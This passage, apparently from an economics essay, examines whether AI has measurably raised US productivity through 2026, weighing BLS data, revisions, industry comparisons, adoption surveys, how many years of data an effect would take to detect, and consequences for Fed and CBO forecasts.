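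Generative AI's share was probably small. Software already contributed 0.4 points a year before 2017, so at most the other 0.6 could be new. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which leaves only about two of the seven years. To account for an average of 0.6 points over seven years, generative AI would have had to add 2.1 points a year in 2023 and 2024, which is more than productivity grew on average from all causes. Older kinds of machine learning may have contributed before then, but so did cloud computing and the software companies bought for remote work.

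A change in the statistics may also have contributed. The US government introduced a new price index for cloud services that accounts for improvements in quality, and applied it to data from 2016 onwards. This does not affect total GDP, but it changes each industry's measured growth and could make the software industries' productivity appear to accelerate at about the time the comparison begins.

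For 2018 to 2023, Corrado's slides show that finance, retail and manufacturing were among the six industries that spent the most on AI software, yet all three *reduced* overall TFP growth. Heavy users should be doing well if AI were already driving growth. Perhaps these industries were in the dip of a J-curve, or perhaps AI had not yet had much effect on them in either direction. Industry productivity figures are not enough to show which explanation is right. This is a general difficulty with the J-curve, because people can use it to excuse almost any disappointing number unless they need separate evidence of adjustment, like the half-finished goods in McElheran's factories.

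### Is AI speeding up research?

Corrado notes in her slides that Acemoglu and the OECD economists explicitly leave out AI's effect on scientific research. Bontadini and colleagues include commercial research but leave out the possibility that AI could change how science works. By late 2026, there was evidence that this omission mattered in at least two fields.

The most detailed evidence concerns AI research itself. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress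 from accelerating further over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. In that case, AI's help would have raised the pace by only about a third. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in the introduction to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers.

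Even if the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic is taken at face value, by METR's formula it amounted to slightly less than three times as much work overall, and the models improved only about twice as fast.

Both projections assume that AI stays as it is, so faster progress would affect them, but its effect on tasks that AI already speeds up is limited. At the rate of progress in Merali's experiment, a task that AI had cut from an hour to 33 minutes would take 14 minutes after ten more years, or 6 minutes at twice that rate. The faster rate saves only 8 more minutes, so most of the economic value of the extra progress would have to come from AI that can do new kinds of work.

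Mathematics is the other field with clear results. Baily and colleagues mention competition problems as an example of what AI had mastered. In 2026, AI systems solved famous problems that had been open for decades, which weakens the argument that AI can only recombine what it has learned.

Both fields suit AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof or a benchmark score quickly, and mathematicians and programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. If developing a drug takes ten years, including two years of analysis and writing, AI that did the analysis and writing instantly would shorten the process to eight years. That 25% increase in speed is far less than what is possible in mathematics.

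### The case for and against explosive growth

The argument for explosive growth is that better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce still better AI. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, some economic models predict that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from METR's results and suggests that AI capable of fully improving itself may be less than a year away, though he calls the extrapolation naive.

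Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI's abilities double in 12 months, and that this doubles the speed of research. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research.

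METR's finding suggests that Anthropic was on the accelerating path in 2026, but one year of data cannot show how long the acceleration will last. Experiments also need computing power, and if researchers spend half of a project waiting for them to run, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace.

Bontadini and colleagues doubt that diminishing returns will set in soon. They argue that even if each model gains less from extra data, companies can adapt a finished model for many purposes at little cost. Their estimate also leaves out the benefits firms get from copying one another's ideas, so it could be too low. But large companies increasingly keep their software and data secret, which makes copying harder.

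Faster AI research would not necessarily cause explosive growth in the whole economy. If productivity growth in the US software industries doubled from 5.6% to 11.2% a year, labor productivity would grow 0.9 percentage points faster, according to the formulas of Bontadini and colleagues. That would be a historic boom, but far from the growth of more than 10% a year that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

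Much faster growth would require AI to take over a large share of all work. The table shows what would happen if AI did part of the economy's work instantly and at no cost, and people moved to the rest. It uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value in the September scenarios by Korinek and colleagues.

| Share of work AI takes over | Total output | Growth if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
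| 10% | 1.2 times as much | 2% a year |
| 30% | 2 times | 7% a year |
| 50% | 4 times | 15% a year |
| 90% | 100 times | 58% a year |

AI alone would produce growth of 10% a year for a decade only if it completely took over almost 40% of all work. Economists who agree about AI's progress can therefore still disagree about growth. Some expect AI to remain a tool for office work, so they think all other kinds of work will limit growth. Others expect it to run laboratories and factories too, and see few tasks that could do so.

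The table leaves out new products, which could increase the gains, and the time needed to build things, which would delay them. AI would need an enormous number of robots to take over most physical work, and existing factories would have to build the first ones.

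## Do productivity figures for 2025 and 2026 show an effect of AI?

US labor productivity has grown faster in the last few years than it did in the decade before the pandemic. TFP growth has picked up less, although both projections imply that AI's gains should appear in TFP. The national figures are compatible with either a small effect of AI or no effect.

Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth was faster in four of the previous ten quarters and close to zero in several others. Because quarterly rates vary this much, the change over a full year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a full-year increase of 2.1%. The average annual rate since 1947 is also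 2.1%.

### Growth before and after the pandemic

The table shows average annual growth in private businesses outside farming. It combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published in March, with the agency's yearly series for labor productivity and TFP.

| Period | Labor productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
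| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2021 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | −1.6% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

TFP growth fell by almost half in 2025, to 0.2 points above its average for 2007–2019. AI use was spreading quickly that year, so the timing does not fit well with the view that AI caused the faster growth. Most of the 2.2% rise in labor productivity came from sources other than TFP. More capital per hour of work contributed 0.9 points, and a more experienced and educated workforce contributed 0.4.

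Average productivity growth depends heavily on the starting year. Labor productivity grew by an average of 2.5% a year from 2023 to 2025, one percentage point faster than before the pandemic. Including 2022 lowers the average to 1.5%, the same as the pre-pandemic rate. Part of the growth since 2023 may therefore have been a recovery from that bad year. The six-year average is 2.2%, but it includes 2020, when average output per hour rose because many low-paid workers lost their jobs.

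Quarterly estimates also change after publication, sometimes by more than the effect that economists are looking for.

| Quarter | First estimate, annual rate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% again |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The later second-quarter figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the June cut to the first-quarter figure surprised forecasters, who had expected 0.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reversed the cut in August in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

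These revisions look large partly because the agency reports quarterly changes as annual rates. A rate of 3.6% means output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months. If statisticians later find that output was 0.1% higher than they thought, the annual rate rises by 0.4 percentage points.

In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Its estimate of 2024 TFP growth for private businesses has also risen, from 1.3% at first to 1.5% in *Revised total factor productivity 2024* and 1.6% in the March release. The total revision of 0.3 percentage points is as large as the low end of Schief's projection.

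### Brynjolfsson's case for a payoff

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, a co-author of the customer-support study, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters thought GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Producing more with almost the same number of workers implies higher productivity. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He thought the economy was entering a "harvest phase", the rising part of a J-curve.

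Later data weakened the case. In the official quarterly series, productivity grew 2.1% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024. Nonfarm business output grew at a rate of only 1.3% in the fourth quarter. Measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, productivity growth in 2025 was 2.5%, which is much closer to Brynjolfsson's figure, so he may have measured it that way. But on that basis growth in 2024 was 2.3%, only 0.2 percentage points lower.

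The revision to jobs cannot explain most of the gap between 1.4% and 2.7%. The US has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so removing 403,000 of them lowers total employment by about 0.25%. If hours fell in proportion, productivity growth would be a quarter of a point higher.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, Ma reports. He also saw none in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics disagreed, at least about information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown accepted that earlier job cuts had followed overhiring in the pandemic but argued that continued cuts during a boom pointed to AI.

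Brown's evidence is more specific than the national total, but this industry's productivity was growing quickly long before generative AI. One quarter of data is not enough to separate AI's effect from that existing growth. Brynjolfsson himself wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. In the three quarters after the year he described, growth was weak twice and strong once.

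### Hiring, spare workers and data centers

CSIS offers a different explanation for the faster growth since 2022. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later let the surplus shrink. Suppose a hotel chain keeps 110 workers for work that needs 100. If ten leave and the chain serves as many guests as before, output per hour rises by 10% without any new technology. The increase then stops because the chain has no more spare workers.

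Labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output grew at about the same pace. In the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. Philip Luck, who wrote the CSIS analysis, therefore compares the recent years to the recovery after 2009, when firms produced more without hiring much.

This arithmetic does not rule out AI, as Luck accepts, because a technology that replaced labor would also let firms produce the same output with fewer hours. Luck also describes hours as falling, which is too strong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded rises of 0.4% in 2025 and 0.2% over the year to mid-2026, so hours have been roughly flat. Three years is also a long time for companies to keep shedding workers they hired for the pandemic recovery.

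Weak hiring could even hold productivity down, a possibility that Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) raised in November. When few firms are hiring, an engineer whose job wastes her skills has trouble finding a better one.

Spending on data centers can raise measured productivity before anybody uses AI to work faster. *Higher U.S. Productivity Growth*, a newsletter article, points out that this investment needs a lot of capital and little labor. For example, most workers might produce $100 an hour while a few, in data centers and the industries that supply them, produce $300. If 1% of all working hours moved from the first group to the second, average output per hour would rise by about 2%, even though output per hour within each group stayed the same.

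The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* supports a version of this argument. Labor productivity has grown faster than TFP since 2022, during the surge of investment in AI and its infrastructure. The paper concludes that workers so far have better tools, but that the economy has not made the broader gains that TFP is supposed to capture.

Their measure of TFP removes changes in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. If the same factory staff work harder, ordinary TFP rises even though the technology hasn't changed. CSIS cites growth of just 0.07% in the adjusted measure over the four quarters to early 2026, when labor productivity grew by about 2.5%.

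That is the strongest single number against a boom, but it covers only one year, and the San Francisco Fed has to estimate effort, which nobody can observe directly. The bank acknowledges on its *Total Factor Productivity* page that the quarterly data do not allow some of the corrections in the original method. Companies that spend time reorganizing around AI would also lower measured TFP for a while.

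### Are industries that use more AI growing faster?

Comparing industries is a better test than watching the national total, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects heavy and light users of AI alike. Researchers have found mixed results.

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, combined quarterly productivity data for each industry with a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI. They compared the national productivity trend in 2010–2019 with the trend from mid-2022 to mid-2025. Industries where more firms used AI had faster productivity growth. But a small group of industries produced most of the national improvement, and differences in AI use explained little of it.

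Both findings can be true. Suppose software makes up 5% of the economy and its productivity growth rises from 5% to 6% a year. Trade makes up 15% and uses little AI, and its productivity growth rises from 1% to 3%. Productivity still grows twice as fast in software, the industry that uses more AI. But software adds 0.05 percentage points to the rise in national productivity growth, while trade adds 0.30.

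A similar St. Louis Fed study, Bass and Leukhina's *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery* (2025), found the same association. It also found faster growth in industries with more college graduates. Those industries are often the ones that use AI more, which makes it hard to credit AI with the difference.

CSIS tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million Claude conversations. None predicted which industries cut back on labor after 2022 or where productivity accelerated through 2024. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cutbacks, even after controlling for each AI measure.

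The CSIS test checks whether growth sped up, which is better than checking whether it was fast, because an industry that has always grown quickly should not count as evidence for a new technology's effect. But the published industry data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and finding no evidence of an effect in a limited number of industries doesn't rule out a modest one. Luck claims only to rule out effects large enough to change growth across whole industries by 2024.

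Company-level evidence has a similar gap. Executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than researchers could find in indicators such as revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and the Fed attributed the difference to "delayed output realizations". For example, a software company whose engineers finish a product two months early earns nothing extra until customers buy it.

There are at least two other possible reasons. Executives may overestimate the gain, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Competition may also force companies to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices. If an accounting firm does 10% more tax returns but has to cut its price by 9%, its revenue stays about the same although its real output has risen. National statistics should include that gain if statisticians measure the price cut correctly, but a study based on company revenue would not.

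### How many firms and workers use AI?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In a Gallup survey of employees in the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day.

These figures measure different things. Gallup's 53% includes people who use a chatbot only a few times a year. The Census figure counts businesses, so a small shop has the same weight as a company with 10,000 employees, and the manager who answers may not know what AI tools the staff use.

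Neither figure is directly comparable with the OECD scenarios, in which 30% to 60% of firms use AI regularly in *core* functions by 2034. In 2024, 9% of firms used AI at all and 4% used it in core functions. If that ratio still holds, about 11% of firms now use AI in core functions. A simple S-shaped curve from 4% in 2024 to 60% in 2034 would pass through about 8% in 2026, so adoption may be slightly ahead of the fast scenario, unless most of the new users use AI only occasionally.

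AI use is still low enough that a large national effect would be surprising. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily do a quarter of their work with it, and everyone else gains nothing, AI speeds up 4% of all work. With the OECD's gain of 30% per task, output per hour would be 1.2% higher than without AI. That is 0.3 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, or 0.6 if nearly all of the gain came in the last two years.

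The quarter is a guess, and daily users probably earn more than average, which would raise the result. But by this calculation, AI could already be contributing about as much as the low end of Schief's range without being visible in the national data.

### How many years would it take to see the effect?

If productivity would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year, as in 2007–2019, an AI effect of 0.3 percentage points would raise average growth to 1.8%, an effect of 1 point to 2.5%, and an effect of 1.8 points to 3.3%. These effects are hard to detect because growth varies from year to year for many other reasons.

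The standard deviation of labor productivity growth, roughly its typical distance from the average, was 1.8 points from 2021 to 2025, mainly because of the fall in 2022. A value of about 1 point is a reasonable assumption for calmer times. The number of years needed is then approximately:

years = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 2.8 gives a four-in-five chance of finding a real effect with the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

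| Effect of AI, points a year | Years needed in calm times | Years needed with swings like 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 90 | about 280 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 26 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 8 |

National data could confirm or refute a figure like McCrory's within the decade. They could never confirm the low end of Schief's range, because detecting an effect that small would take about ninety years and it is projected to last only ten. Even an effect of 1 percentage point would be easy to miss in the short run, since growth in calm times would still fall below its previous average about one year in six.

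The formula treats each year as independent, but a good year often follows a bad one, so long averages are steadier than the table implies. The formula also assumes that AI has its full effect from the first year. If the effect builds up slowly, as the S-shaped adoption curves suggest, the early years provide little evidence of it and detecting it takes longer.

Productivity growth in 2023–2025, the years since ChatGPT, was 1 point above the 2007–2019 average. By the same reasoning, if annual growth has a standard deviation of 1 point, chance would produce a gap at least that large, up or down, about one time in twelve. The underlying growth rate may well have changed, but the test cannot show that AI was the cause, and the period starts right after a bad year, 2022.

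More years of data will not settle what productivity growth would have been without AI. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) compares recent business-sector growth of 2.5% a year with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004. Recent growth is 1 percentage point above the 2005–2022 rate but only 0.4 points above the average since 1947, which is 2.1%. The choice between these baselines therefore changes the measured acceleration by 0.6 points, twice the low end of Schief's range.

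Industry and company data can show an effect sooner because researchers can compare AI users with non-users in the same year. But these comparisons miss gains that spread to everyone, such as cheaper software.

### What the Fed and budget forecasters do in the meantime

Policymakers have to act on these figures long before anyone can be sure what they mean. Anna Paulson, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, spoke at the January meeting about an economy that was growing while adding few jobs. If AI is the reason, the economy can grow faster without causing inflation. But if firms are only drawing on underused staff, they will soon have to hire again to keep growing, and the economy may have very little room to expand, despite appearances.

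Whether the productivity gain lasts matters for interest rates because productivity growth holds down labor costs. In the year to mid-2026, hourly pay rose by 3.7% and productivity by 2.2%, so the labor cost of each unit of output rose by 1.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If productivity had grown by 1.5% instead, with the same pay growth, that cost would have risen by about 2.2%, slightly more than the Fed's 2% inflation target. A central bank that mistakes a temporary gain for a lasting one could keep interest rates too low, while the opposite mistake could lead it to keep rates too high and people out of work unnecessarily.

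In *The AI Moment?*, published in February, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly (2026) called AI's effect on productivity uncertain and argued that the Fed should look for early signs both in the data and in businesses. When the 3.6% figure came out in November, 24/7 Wall St. commented that it gave the Fed room to cut rates. The same day, the site reported that the Fed's Beth Hammack was pushing for gradual rate increases as inflation worsened.

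In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the forecasts that Congress uses, included some gains from AI in its productivity forecast for the first time, CSIS reports. Luck warns that the forecast relies on these gains to offset the cost of trade barriers and limits on immigration.

The CBO estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would reduce federal deficits by a total of about $300 billion over ten years. If that relationship holds for larger changes, the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 points of labor productivity growth would reduce deficits by $1.2 trillion to $3.9 trillion over the same period, and McCrory's figure of 1.8 points would reduce them by $5.4 trillion.

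Luck estimates that the government could have to borrow an additional $2.2 trillion if the recent productivity gains turn out to be temporary. That corresponds to an error of about 0.7 points a year, which would result if the labor-driven part of the post-2022 acceleration reversed. This figure is not the size of the CBO's adjustment for AI.

The effect on the budget depends on when the gains arrive as well as how large they are. If AI adds 0.1 points to growth every year for a decade, output is 0.1% higher in the first year and 1% higher in the tenth, and the government collects extra tax throughout. If AI instead adds nothing for five years and 0.2 points a year after that, output reaches the same level in year ten, but the extra output over the decade is a little more than half as large. The saving falls from $300 billion to about $160 billion, before counting interest.
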